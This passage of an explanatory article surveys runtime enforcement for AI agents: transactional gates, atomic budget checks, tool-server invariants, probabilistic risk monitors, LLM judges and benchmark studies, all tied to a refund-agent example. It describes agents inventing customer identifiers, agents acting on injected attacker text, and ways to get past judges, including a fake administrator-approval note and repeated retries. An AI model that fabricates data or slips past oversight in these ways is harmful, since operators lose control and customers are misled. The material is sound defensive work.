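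This would help the shop when the agent drafts an email to a courier and requests a refund in the same task. The final check could find that the email's text came from another customer's record before either the email or the money is sent.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each with a harmful effect that emerges over several steps. An unprotected agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defences, such as tool policies, sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 only afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45.

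The comparison somewhat favours Cordon, because the researchers designed the workflows around the weakness it addresses and wrote the stand-ins themselves. Each workflow also faced only one kind of defence, whereas a company would normally combine several. A system that refused everything would also score 45, so the tests on ordinary tasks matter. On a subset of tau-bench, the agent succeeded 90.0% of the time with Cordon and 87.5% without it. On a subset of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it succeeded every time either way.

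Rolling back took about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could resume work correctly in all 15 trials. Restoring files with Git left a median of 73 differences, because Git does not change untracked files.

These results do not show one drawback of delaying requests, which is that an agent can't use the answer to a request that is still in the outbox. If its next step needs the payment service's confirmation number, the developer has to split the task into two transactions, and the first commits before the second is checked.

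Cordon also can't recall a message once it has released it. If a crash during a release leaves it unclear whether the message went out, Cordon does not resend it and leaves the case for review. It can't contain tools whose effects it doesn't observe. The prototype has about 14,400 lines of code, far too many for one person to read and verify.

### Two refunds at the same moment

Prevention also requires that checks and effects take turns. Suppose the shop has refunded $450 today, and two conversations each request an approved refund of $40:

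| Step | Refund A | Refund B | Money refunded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a total of $450 | | $450 |
| 2 | | Reads a total of $450 | $450 |
| 3 | Finds $490 within the $500 limit and pays | | $490 |
| 4 | | Finds $490 within the $500 limit and pays | $530 |

Both checks were correct for the total they read. If each refund then saves the $490 total it calculated, the stored total will be $490 and won't reflect the overspending.

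*Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) calls this "stale authorization" and points out that human review lengthens the same gap. A supervisor may start reviewing a $40 refund at noon, when the total is $450, and approve it at two, after other refunds have used up the rest of the cap. Unless the shop reserved the $40 at noon, it has to check the cap again at two.

The fix is to check the total and change it in one indivisible step. In a database, a single command can do both:

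```
UPDATE day_total
SET spent = spent + 40
WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND spent + 40 <= 500
```

The database applies competing updates to the same row one after the other. Refund A raises the total to $490. For refund B, the condition is now 530 ≤ 500, which is false, so the command changes nothing and the gate rejects the refund. The gate sends a payment only after the update has succeeded, and returns the $40 to the budget if the payment definitely fails.

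### When old information makes an action unsafe

A cruder defence is to refuse an action if any data has changed since the agent last read it. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how many safe actions this would block. For 16 infrastructure operations, such as deleting an unused file or granting an approved role, they changed the data between the agent's read and its write. Some changes, such as withdrawing permission for the action, made it unsafe, while others, such as updating an audit field, did not affect its safety.

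The researchers ran 3,520 scripted trials for each guard on a real database, 1,600 of them with a harmless change:

| Guard | Unsafe writes, all trials | Safe actions blocked, harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| Separate check just before the write | 45.5% | 0% |
| Refuse if anything in the system changed | 0% | 100% |
| Refuse if this record's version changed | 0% | 80% |
| Recheck the safety conditions within the write | 0% | 0% |

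The 45.5% matches the share of trials in which the researchers planted a dangerous change, so unprotected writes went wrong in every one of those trials. It is not an estimate of how often outdated information makes real actions unsafe.

The separate check did no better than having no guard because the researchers made the change exactly between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, the separate check let through at most 0.2% unsafe writes, compared with 66.0% for no check in one busy setting. The agent's thinking time in that setting was 0.3 seconds, far longer than the gap between check and write. The separate check might be good enough for an internal tool, but I would not rely on it for refunds, since a fraudster can deliberately send many requests at once.

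Version checks can also fail when they rely on the agent to state which version of the record it saw. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version. Across three models, relying on the agent's stated version let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions. When the surrounding software recorded the version instead, no unsafe writes occurred.

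Rechecking the conditions gave the best results, but only for conditions someone had written down. Zheng and colleagues tested five other dangers, including an expired approval and an exhausted quota, and the guard missed all five in every trial.

One of the five was deleting a file that somebody had just referenced in another table. Making the command check that table first was not enough. In 100 trials where the new reference and the deletion overlapped, the command deleted the file every time, because it read the table as it was before the reference was added. The problem disappeared when both operations had to take the same lock first. The shop would have the same problem if it calculated its daily total by adding up a table of refunds instead of keeping the total in one row.

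The wording of a refusal also affects how often models retry a blocked action. The researchers gave four small open models a notice that the record had changed, along with possibly outdated data, and the models retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of blocks. When the notice named the failed condition and its current value, they retried after 1.6%. The gate would stop these retries anyway, but having fewer of them reduces wasted work.

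### When the monitor gives no answer

If a monitor crashes, times out or returns an error, a fail-open system allows the action and a fail-closed system blocks it.

A shop with 10,000 conversations a day will receive about 70 during a ten-minute outage of the approval database. Failing closed delays any refunds requested in those conversations, while failing open pays them unchecked and gives fraudsters a reason to overload the monitor. The shop could choose separately for each action, failing closed for refunds and outgoing email and failing open when the agent is only reading the public returns policy.

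Missing events are a subtler failure, because the monitor still produces results, but from an incomplete history. When AgenticRV detects a gap in the events sent to a monitor, it marks that monitor as out of sync so that the system does not rely on the monitor's old state.

Sometimes the gate works but the payment service doesn't respond. The money may or may not have gone out, and the agent is likely to try again. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) explains that single-use approval tokens don't solve this, because the system may issue a new token for the second attempt. Each token then releases one payment, and the customer receives two.

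The paper's remedy, CapLease, attaches the budget to the original authorisation rather than to the token. It also gives every retry the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets the payment service detect a repeated request. In the shop, both attempts to refund $120 would carry the key for approval A-318, and the service would issue only one refund.

Deterministic enforcement doesn't remove the need for any of this, and a consistent decision can still be wrong. If someone types $5,000 into the rule instead of the intended $500, the gate will allow the extra refunds every time. If a fraudster steals a supervisor's password and enters an approval, the gate will accept it. Determinism doesn't settle the order of events either. If two $40 refunds are requested when only $50 remains, the gate approves whichever reaches the database first.

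### Eight invariants in tool servers

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested a set of such rules in software that connects agents to tools through MCP. There are eight invariants:

1. A tool's description never gives anyone permission to use it.
2. A person's approval counts only if the caller also has permission.
3. The server works out for itself which file or record a call will touch.
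4. Permissions belong to a particular caller, including anyone to whom the owner has delegated access.
5. Each permission covers specific actions and resources, can expire, and can be withdrawn.
6. When the agent transfers data through the controlled channel, the server checks both the source and the destination.
7. Every refusal leaves a record tied to that request.
8. An approval applies to one exact request and works once.

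Liu compared five set-ups on 18 scripted attacks and 25 legitimate tasks. The common controls include scanning tool descriptions, checking who owns a file and asking for approval:

| Set-up | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Common controls, every prompt approved | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Common controls, risky prompts declined | 3 of 18 | 14 of 25 |
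| HCP, a central runtime with all eight invariants | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| A separate gateway with all eight invariants | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

The two middle rows show that an approval prompt achieves little unless it is combined with permissions. A person who always agrees lets most attacks through, and one who always declines blocks much of the legitimate work. The perfect scores in the last two rows are less informative, because Liu wrote the invariants, the attacks and both systems, but they do show that the protection doesn't depend on one design.

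Liu also removed 16 checks from HCP one at a time. Without the check for a matching permission, six more of the 18 attacks succeeded. Seven of the removals let no additional attack succeed, but separate tests aimed at each missing check found a difference for six of them. The exception was the audit log, which only records. A developer who kept only the checks that affected the results of the 18 attacks would therefore have left gaps.

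Tests with live models produced few attacks to stop. Liu tested two models, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 24 tasks from AgentDojo. The attacker's text reached GPT-6.1 Sol in 141 sessions, and the model never acted on it. DeepSeek V4 Pro achieved the attacker's goal four times without protection. With the gateway or HCP in place, it made ten calls towards such goals, all of which were blocked. In a follow-up with three other models, none attempted the attack, even without protection.

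The controls also interfered with legitimate work. On follow-up tasks that involved no attack, the agents succeeded in 68 of 69 sessions without controls, 60 of 68 with the gateway and 59 of 67 with HCP. Liu had based the permissions on one reference solution for each task, so the controls could refuse an agent that chose a different date or title.

The last set of tests ran prescribed calls against real MCP servers. Permissions on individual calls stopped a write to a forbidden file, but they let the agent read a secret and pass it as ordinary text to a permitted destination. Restricting the whole session after the agent read a secret prevented this leak but also blocked an unrelated note.

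The most precise method gave the agent only a handle, a reference that let it pass the secret on without reading it. This stopped the forbidden copy and let the unrelated note through. It didn't help when the agent already knew the secret from somewhere else. If the secret's label was missing or wrong, every system in the test leaked the secret.

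## Estimating risk where no exact rule decides the case

The gate can enforce the approval rule because the history contains the answer. For other requirements it doesn't. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, went through the policies of three agent benchmarks and asked which requirements ordinary program code could enforce:

| Benchmark | Agent | Enforceable in code |
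|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 42 of 51 |
| CAR-bench | In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 |

That is 74% overall, and nearly all of these requirements need only simple checks, such as comparing an argument with a database field. The share is a rough guide, because the researchers judged enforceability themselves and language models wrote the medical policy. The remaining requirements concerned the agent's tone, invented information, the order in which it gathers details, and common sense. One customer-service rule forbids offering compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it". A program could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation", but few customers would phrase their request that way.

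Exact rules also don't show how a run is likely to continue. Halfway through a conversation, the verdict on the whole approval rule is "undecided" whether the agent is about to finish or likely to fail. Endless loops are an extreme case. An agent that looks up order 4417 for the fortieth time may break no rule with any single call, and no finite record can prove that it will never stop. The shop can add an exact rule that caps lookups at 20 per conversation, but someone has to choose that number, and a legitimate conversation may need more.

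### How AgentGuard turns steps into probabilities

Koohestani (2025), in *AgentGuard*, describes a monitor that estimates where a run is heading. It works in five steps:

1. The developer lists the agent's possible states and actions in a configuration file. For an agent that repairs software, the states might include "collect information", "try to fix the bug", "fixed" and "failed".
2. Each time the agent uses a tool, a line of logging code records a transition, which consists of the old state, the action and the new state.
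3. A background process counts the transitions and updates a Markov decision process, a model that gives the chance of each next state for every state and action.
4. At intervals, AgentGuard passes the model to Storm, a probabilistic model checker. Storm computes the chance of reaching a given state, or the expected number of steps to the end.
5. If a result crosses a limit, AgentGuard can run a function that the developer wrote, for example to alert somebody or stop the agent.

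The expected number of steps helps with loops, since a very high value suggests that the agent is going round in circles.

A Markov decision process leaves the choice of action open, so Storm computes a best or worst case over all choices. Koohestani's examples include the maximum chance of success and the minimum number of cycles, which both assume the agent always chooses well. For a safety warning, the shop would ask for the maximum chance of reaching the bad state. This may overstate the risk, because it assumes the agent always makes the worst choice.

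Koohestani connected AgentGuard to RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools, as a proof of concept. The paper reports no detection rate, false alarm rate or running time, so readers can't judge how good the warnings are. Developers still have to define the states by hand, and Koohestani expects that rechecking a complex model could become slow.

### A chain with one retry state

Suppose the payment service returns an error and the shop's agent enters a "retry" state. From there:

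- with probability 0.7, the next attempt succeeds
- with probability 0.2, it fails and the agent is back in the retry state
- with probability 0.1, the agent gives up and tells the customer that the money is on its way

The last outcome is the bad state. A gate on payments would not catch it, because no payment takes place. This model is a Markov chain, because probabilities alone determine each step.

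Let *x* be the chance of ever reaching the bad state from the retry state. The agent either goes there at once or returns to the retry state, where the chance is *x* again:

```
x = 0.1 + 0.2x
x = 0.1 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.125
```

The chance is 12.5%. If the shop sets its limit at 10%, the monitor issues a warning as soon as the agent enters the retry state, but it issues none if the limit is 15%. If one payment in 20 fails at first, the chance before the first attempt is only about 0.6%, so with the 10% limit the warning would come after the error but before the false promise.

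With more states, the division becomes a matrix calculation. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies it to recorded agent runs, using a table *Q* of the probabilities of moving between unfinished states. The matrix (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹ gives the expected number of visits to each state. Here *Q* contains only the 0.2 chance of another retry, so the agent visits the retry state 1/0.8 = 1.25 times on average. If that chance were 0.95, the average would be 20 visits.

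In the paper's example, a team wants to know how a larger step budget would affect its refund agent. In the retry chain, the agent succeeds 70% of the time with one attempt, 84% with two, and 87.5% with unlimited attempts. The chance of a false promise rises from 10% to 12% and then 12.5%, so a second attempt raises the chance of success far more than the chance of a false promise.

These results depend on how accurate the probabilities are. Suppose the probabilities come from 100 recorded visits to the retry state, of which 70 led to success, 20 to another retry and 10 to the bad state. Of the 80 visits that didn't lead to another retry, 10 (12.5%) led to the bad state, and the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 7% to 22%. The shop's limit of 10% lies inside the interval, so we can't tell from these records whether the warning is justified.

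### ProbGuard's warnings and errors

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of forecast. An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers becomes a state. Before deployment, ProbGuard counts the moves between states in recorded runs and uses the counts to build a Markov chain. During a run, it looks up the chance of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold.

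The first domain was simulated driving, with traffic laws and collisions as the rules. Across seven scenarios that ended in a violation, ProbGuard always gave some warning, but how much depended on the threshold:

| Warns if the chance of staying safe is below | Average warning time, by scenario | Safe drives with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 50% | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
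| 70% | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that raised an alarm on every safe drive. At the setting without false alarms, warnings came less than a second ahead in three of the seven scenarios. The driving software, Apollo, contains no language model, so these times are weak evidence of how early a monitor could warn of a language model's mistakes.

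The second domain did use one. GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, controlled a simulated household robot:

| Response to a warning | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop the robot | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop the robot | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop the robot | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop the robot | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Add the warning to the model's prompt | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |

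The strictest stopping rule prevented most of the harm but also kept most of the work from getting done. Adding the warning to the prompt preserved far more of the work and still cut unsafe runs by 65%. Dantas and colleagues cite this figure in their survey as the effect of runtime monitoring. But the model can continue despite the warning, and about one run in seven was still unsafe.

### What the statistical guarantee covers

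ProbGuard offers a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With enough recorded runs, the estimated chance of staying safe lies within a chosen margin of the true one, at a chosen level of confidence. For a margin of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the household tasks require between 530 and about 100,000 runs. The driving scenarios require 185 to 1,016, under a weaker version of the guarantee. The experiments used 30 runs per task or scenario, to test whether the warnings were useful with little data. With so few runs, the guarantee does not cover any of the results in the two tables.

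A margin of 10 points is also wide. With an estimate of 12.5% for the retry state, the true value could be anywhere from 2.5% to 22.5%.

The stronger guarantee is impractical for driving because the car stays in the same state over 99.9% of the time, which magnifies small errors in the estimated probabilities of the rare moves. Suppose an agent stays put with probability 0.999, succeeds with 0.0009 and fails with 0.0001 at each step. Its chance of eventual failure is 10%. If the true probability of failing at each step is 0.0002, that chance is 18%.

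When records are few, ProbGuard's estimates also depend on how it treats unseen moves. It normally adds one to the count of every move that makes sense, so that unseen moves aren't treated as impossible. Suppose the shop's agent had visited the retry state ten times, with eight successes, two retries and no false promise. The adjusted counts would be 9, 3 and 1. Because a retry returns the agent to the same state, the estimated chance that it eventually makes a false promise would be 1/(9 + 1) = 10%, even though none had been recorded.

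### When the agent or its inputs change

A learned chain describes the agent that produced the records. Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 visits to the retry state, 10% of which led straight to a false promise, and then switches to a model that makes a false promise after 30% of such visits. ProbGuard does not update its chain during deployment, so its estimate would stay at 10%. A monitor that keeps updating, as AgentGuard does, would adjust slowly if it weighted all visits equally. After 100 visits by the new model, its estimate would be 130 out of 1,100, or 11.8%. Discarding the old counts would give an estimate near 30%, but it would be based on only 100 visits.

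*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) gives more cautious estimates and proves that its monitors converge to an ideal one. But more data does not help if it describes a model the shop no longer uses.

A Markov chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. In the example, the chance of a false promise is therefore 12.5% on both the first retry and the tenth, though a real agent may well behave differently by the tenth. The developer can split the state into "first retry" and "later retry", but then each has fewer records. ProbGuard acknowledges that its guarantee does not cover a poor choice of states.

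*Measuring the Unmeasurable* proposes two tests of these assumptions. One compares the chain with a version that also remembers the previous state. The other compares predicted and actual times to success, and can reveal drift. If the chain fails either test, the developer should divide the records before pooling them. On seven controlled sets of runs, chains fitted to half the data predicted the success rates in the other half to within about 5 percentage points. The paper leaves tests on raw benchmark recordings to future work. Passing both tests on last month's runs would not protect the shop from a fraudster who arrives today.

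The monitor also changes the agent's behaviour. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that recordings made without blocking can't always show what blocking will do. Two agents may behave identically until the first block, after which one stops and the other attempts a new violation. In Ray's tests on 389 AgentDojo tasks, a 3-billion-parameter language model checked each call. Thirty-four attacks succeeded only without this check, and five succeeded only with it. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the counts were 29 and 22.

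### Language models as judges

Some developers use a second language model as a judge, which reads the proposed action and its context and scores how likely a violation is. It can detect customer details in an email that a word search would miss, or consider whether a customer really asked for compensation. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, a model can also read a policy in plain English, so nobody has to translate it into a formula.

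Judges seem less suited to forecasting. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict failure from recorded runs, with only each run's final result as the label. With the alarm set for a 10% false alarm rate, which holds only on average, the network caught between 56.1% and 93.0% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. When asked to judge the same kind of partial runs without training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked them no better than a simple statistical detector did.

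A predictor of task failure can miss violations, because an agent can break a rule and still complete its task. Huang and colleagues checked five rules on a retail benchmark and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had counted as successes. A predictor trained on final results learns to classify such runs as good.

Judges also differ widely in accuracy. Ray had 23 judges score the same 132 instructions from AgentDojo, 97 of them users' tasks and 35 attackers' goals. The chance that a judge scored a random attacker's goal above a random user's task ranged from 66% to 86%, where guessing gives 50%. Larger models were not consistently better. The judges saw only the instructions, not the surrounding run.

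Model size mattered more in another of Ray's tests, where the risk depended on context. The two versions in each of 123 pairs had the same action and instruction, but the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted tool output in the other. A 7-billion-parameter judge rated the untrusted version as riskier in 96.7% of pairs, a 3-billion-parameter judge did so in 56.1%, and a half-billion-parameter judge did no better than chance.

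Turning a score into a verdict requires a threshold. Ray used conformal calibration, which runs the judge on known violations and picks a threshold that keeps the expected share of missed violations below a target. For Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, a target of 10% led to 1.0% of violations missed and 78% of harmless instructions blocked. With a target of 5%, the method's thresholds made every judge block everything, mainly because the sample was small. Each calibration used 17 or 18 violations, and with so few the method cannot certify a miss rate below about 5.3%, even for a judge that catches them all.

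The calibration also assumes that future violations resemble the known ones, but an attacker can make them differ. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the request, the share of missed violations rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges.

### Different verdicts on the same input

A language-model judge that samples its words at random can allow an email and block the same email a minute later. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) criticises current guardrails for bringing this randomness into enforcement, and concludes that they need risk assessment and human review. Always choosing the most likely word removes the random sampling, but the score may still change if the provider updates the model or a different conversation precedes the email.

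If a judge's verdicts vary randomly, a sender can keep retrying a forbidden email until it gets through. If the judge blocks the email 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The shop can store the first verdict and reuse it for identical text, but the sender can then change a word to get a new verdict.

### A second layer with shared weaknesses

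Hong and colleagues recommend enforcing requirements in code wherever possible and using judges for the rest. This recommendation is sound. No exact rule can decide whether an email contains a disguised address, but a judge that catches most such emails is better than no check, provided it doesn't block too many legitimate ones.

The main objection is that the judge is the same kind of system as the agent and may read the same hostile text. Suppose an attack fools the agent in 5% of attempts and the judge misses 20% of violations. If the two errors are independent, 1% of attempts succeed. If the wording that fools the agent always fools the judge too, 5% succeed and the judge adds no protection. Ray's false approval note misled most of the judges with plain text alone, which makes this worry plausible, but that test did not measure how often agent and judge fail together.

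Adding another judge raises the same difficulty. Two judges that each miss 20% of violations may together miss anywhere from none to 20%, depending on how much their errors overlap. If either can block an action, their false alarms also add up. A judge that is given only the proposed email and the shop's own records would avoid some hostile text but lose context that might reveal the attack.

### Combining estimates with exact rules

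The safest way to combine the two is to let an estimate restrict what the exact rules permit, but never extend it:

```
if an exact rule is violated:     block
otherwise, if the risk is high:   hold for a person
otherwise:                        release
```

No risk estimate, however low, can release an action that an exact rule forbids, so an attacker who fools the judge still can't get an unapproved refund released. The same limit should apply to the person who reviews held actions. A supervisor who wants an unapproved refund to go ahead enters an approval in the approval system, and the gate checks the refund again.

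Ferrando would discard an unreliable prediction and fall back on ordinary monitoring. That works for refunds, because the exact rules still protect the money. But the judge may be the only check on the text of an outgoing email, so the shop should hold the email if the judge gives no usable answer.

The limit for "high" risk depends on what each mistake costs. In the simplest case, where a decision has no effect on later steps, Ray's analysis gives this rule for a violation with probability *p*:

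```
hold if  p × cost of a violation  ≥  (1 − p) × cost of a needless hold
```

If a false promise costs the shop $40 in complaints and a needless review costs $2, the shop should hold a message once *p* reaches 2/42, or about 4.8%. The retry state's 12.5% is well above that. These costs can change with the workload, because more alarms leave reviewers less time for each one. At 10,000 conversations a day, a judge that flags 2% of the harmless ones creates about 200 needless reviews. The time a refund spends on hold also counts towards the five-day deadline, so the shop needs enough reviewers to clear held refunds in time.

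## What enforcement does to safety, task success and speed

A gate that refused every refund would never break the approval rule, but no customer would get money back. To judge a monitor, the shop has to look at both the block and what happens to the customer's request afterward.

### Ten refunds, three measures

The block rate is the share of forbidden calls that the monitor stops. Task success is the share of tasks that end with the right result, and safe success is the share that end with the right result and contain no violation.

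Suppose the shop owes a refund to each of ten customers, and a supervisor would approve every one if the agent asked:

| Tasks | What happens | Forbidden calls | Blocked | Paid correctly | Paid without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | The agent tries to pay without approval and gives up after one or more blocks | 19 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The agent pays without approval and the monitor misses it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
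| 1 | The agent asks for approval, then pays | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | Total | 20 | 19 (95%) | 2 (20%) | 1 (10%) |

The block rate counts calls, while the other two measures count tasks. If the agent had made each blocked call ten times, the monitor would have stopped 190 of 191 forbidden calls (99.5%), but no more customers would have been paid.

The table doesn't show whether the monitor did any harm. Without it, the same agent might have paid all ten customers, nine of them without approval. Task success would then be 100%, but safe success would still be 10%. To interpret a low safe success rate, we need to know how the same agent does without a monitor.

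### The Verifier Tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap in live agents on tau-bench, using 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, and a task counts as completed if the final database matches a target. Two open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, ran every task three times in each of three designs, for a total of 2,970 runs.

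In the simplest design, the model's tool calls run immediately. In the other two, the same model also acts as a planner, which chooses the next step, and as a verifier, which approves or rejects each proposed action. One verifier uses general checks, and the other also has the company's rules in its instructions. After a rejection, the agent receives the verifier's reason and tries again. If the verifier rejects three proposals in a row, the software carries out the last one anyway, so enforcement is not strict, though this happened in only 28 runs.

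A script then checked every run for three kinds of violation: changing data before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible change without the customer's confirmation, and using invented data such as a made-up customer number.

For GPT-OSS-20B in retail, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden actions. Yet safe success stayed below 5% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, domain and design. Each cell shows task success, then safe success:

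| Model and domain | No verifier | Verifier | Verifier with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7%, 0.0% | 25.3%, 0.7% | 23.3%, 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2%, 0.0% | 20.0%, 0.0% | 21.5%, 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7%, 0.7% | 26.0%, 5.3% | 25.3%, 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9%, 2.6% | 5.5%, 4.4% | 5.5%, 2.9% |

Even without a verifier, the agents almost never finished tasks safely. Adding one never reduced the rate of safe success, and at best raised it only from 0.7% to 5.3%. Task success changed by at most 3.4 percentage points. The study therefore doesn't show that blocking stopped agents from finishing safely.

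The 94.1% is also hard to interpret. The paper describes it in one place as a share of forbidden proposals and in another as a share of runs. If it is a share of proposals, it is hard to reconcile with the audit, which found violations in about 140 of GPT-OSS-20B's retail successes with a verifier. If these came from the 5.9% that the verifier missed, it must have blocked over 2,200 other violations. But it issued only about 2,500 rejections across both models and both domains. The verifier and the audit probably counted different things as violations.

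### Invented names, weak recovery and long tasks

Sah and colleagues trace most of the violations to invented identifiers, which account for over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail violations. In one run, a customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated shop accepted these details, and the agent completed the task. The verifiers had difficulty stopping such calls because they checked the text of each proposed call but kept no record of where its values came from. The researchers propose a gate that rejects any identifier that no earlier lookup returned, a provenance rule much like the one for known payees.

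The audit may also have been too strict. It defines a violation as using an identifier that is "not grounded in retrieved environment state". Read literally, this would include an agent's first lookup of an order number that the customer had typed correctly. That would help explain why GPT-OSS-20B had no safe successes without a verifier.

The paper's other explanation is that agents recover poorly after a rejection, but the results suggest that the agents' general weakness matters more than the rejections. Between 6.0% and 26.2% of runs succeeded after a policy rejection, depending on the model, domain and design. These rates are within about 4 points of the same agents' overall success rates. Runs with only rejections succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs without rejections or tool errors. Runs with only tool errors, such as a badly formed call, succeeded 13.1% of the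 time, and runs with both problems 7.7%. These comparisons can't prove cause, since harder tasks may produce more errors.

Longer tasks give an agent more chances to break a rule. If each step is free of violations 95% of the time, independently of the others, a task of five steps is clean 77% of the time and a task of 20 steps only 36%. Sah and colleagues did not test this directly. They varied how many turns of conversation an agent could take. In the airline tasks without a verifier, GLM-4-9B had completed 14.7% by turn 10 and 28.7% by turn 30, so a short limit would have cut off many of its successes. GPT-OSS-20B gained almost nothing after turn 15. In a separate retail test, raising its limit from 15 turns to 30 increased task success from 3.2% to 5.2%. Going up to 80 turns added nothing, and safe success stayed near zero. (The main experiment gave 21.2% at the same 15-turn limit. The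 paper attributes the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, which seems a weak explanation for a gap that large.)

### Gates that raised task success

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found in *Reason Less, Verify More* that blocking can help an agent finish its task. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. Its cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, even if the airline's policy forbids it. The tool returns no error, the agent can't undo the cancellation, and the run fails because the final database is wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, 78% of failures involved a wrong database and no tool error.

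The researchers put four short functions in front of the tools that change data. These check the following conditions against the database:

- The reservation is eligible for cancellation.
- A baggage change follows the allowance.
- The number of passengers stays the same.
- The agent has read a record before changing it.

A rejected call never reaches the tool, and the agent receives the reason. If a gate's function crashes, the call goes through.

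| Test | Task success without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, same tasks, 15 new runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini, tasks completed in all 5 runs | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 50 tasks, 5 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |
| Eight retail tasks | 62.5% | 57.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for the gain in the first row runs from 4.0 to 21.2 points. For GPT-5.2 it runs from 0.4 to 20.8, and nobody has repeated that test. Most of the gain with GPT-4o-mini came from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, success rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which may be due to chance.

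The cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, none of which appeared in the benchmark's reference solutions. The baggage gate blocked 42 calls, but 40 of them (95%) did appear in those solutions.

In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that policy forbids. The gate reads the booking from the database, so the lie does not affect its decision. On two older OpenAI models, agents with gates succeeded at this task in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 in 16 without gates. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, and the agent failed all five runs.

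The gates did not help in retail, where the tools already reject most forbidden calls. The small loss could be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues attribute most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries.

They wrote the gates from the airline's policy but tested them on the same 50 tasks throughout, so the 15 new runs show that the gain is stable on these tasks but not that it would carry over to others. They also measured task success rather than safe success, so a run that ended with the right database would count as a success even if the agent had never asked the customer to confirm.

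### Why the results differ

| | *The Verifier Tax* | *Reason Less, Verify More* |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | GPT-OSS-20B, GLM-4-9B | GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 50 airline, 115 retail | 50 airline, with corrected answers; 8 retail |
| Checker | The same language model as the agent | Short functions that read the database |
| Main rules | Identity, confirmation, invented data | Cancellation, baggage, passengers, reading first |
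| After a rejection | A written reason; the action runs after three rejections | A fixed reason; the call stays blocked |
| Gain in airline task success | −3.4 to +2.6 points | +10.4 to +12.4 points |

The two studies conflict mainly on airline tasks, where their task success results differ by about ten points. Neither study found a clear gain in retail, and only one measured safe success.

The agents' ability probably explains little of this difference, because GPT-4o-mini's 29.6% without gates is close to GLM-4-9B's 28.7%. The presence of feedback can't explain it either, because both studies gave the agent a reason for each rejection. However, a model's critique may be less accurate than a fixed message.

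The effect on task success probably depends more on which rules are enforced. Blocking a forbidden cancellation raises task success because the cancellation would have left the final database wrong. An agent that skips an identity check often still leaves the database correct, so enforcing the check makes the run safer without raising task success.

The effect of enforcement on task success also depends on the tasks. *PolicyGuide* (2026) divides τ²-bench tasks into those where the agent must refuse and those where it must make a correct change. When the agent must refuse, a block can be nearly enough for success. In one of Sah and colleagues' successes, the verifier stopped a refund on a ticket that didn't qualify, and the agent explained the policy and passed the customer to a human. In the ten-refund example, the shop owed every customer money, so a block alone could never complete a task.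 If five of the ten customers had no right to a refund, a gate that refused everything would score 50%.

### What the agent learns from a refusal

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, varied the feedback while keeping the rules the same. They wrote 45 rules for τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks in Lean, the proof language that Tether also uses. Five Qwen models ran each task with no guard, with a guard that said only that the call had not run, and with a guard that also named the broken rule and gave a hint:

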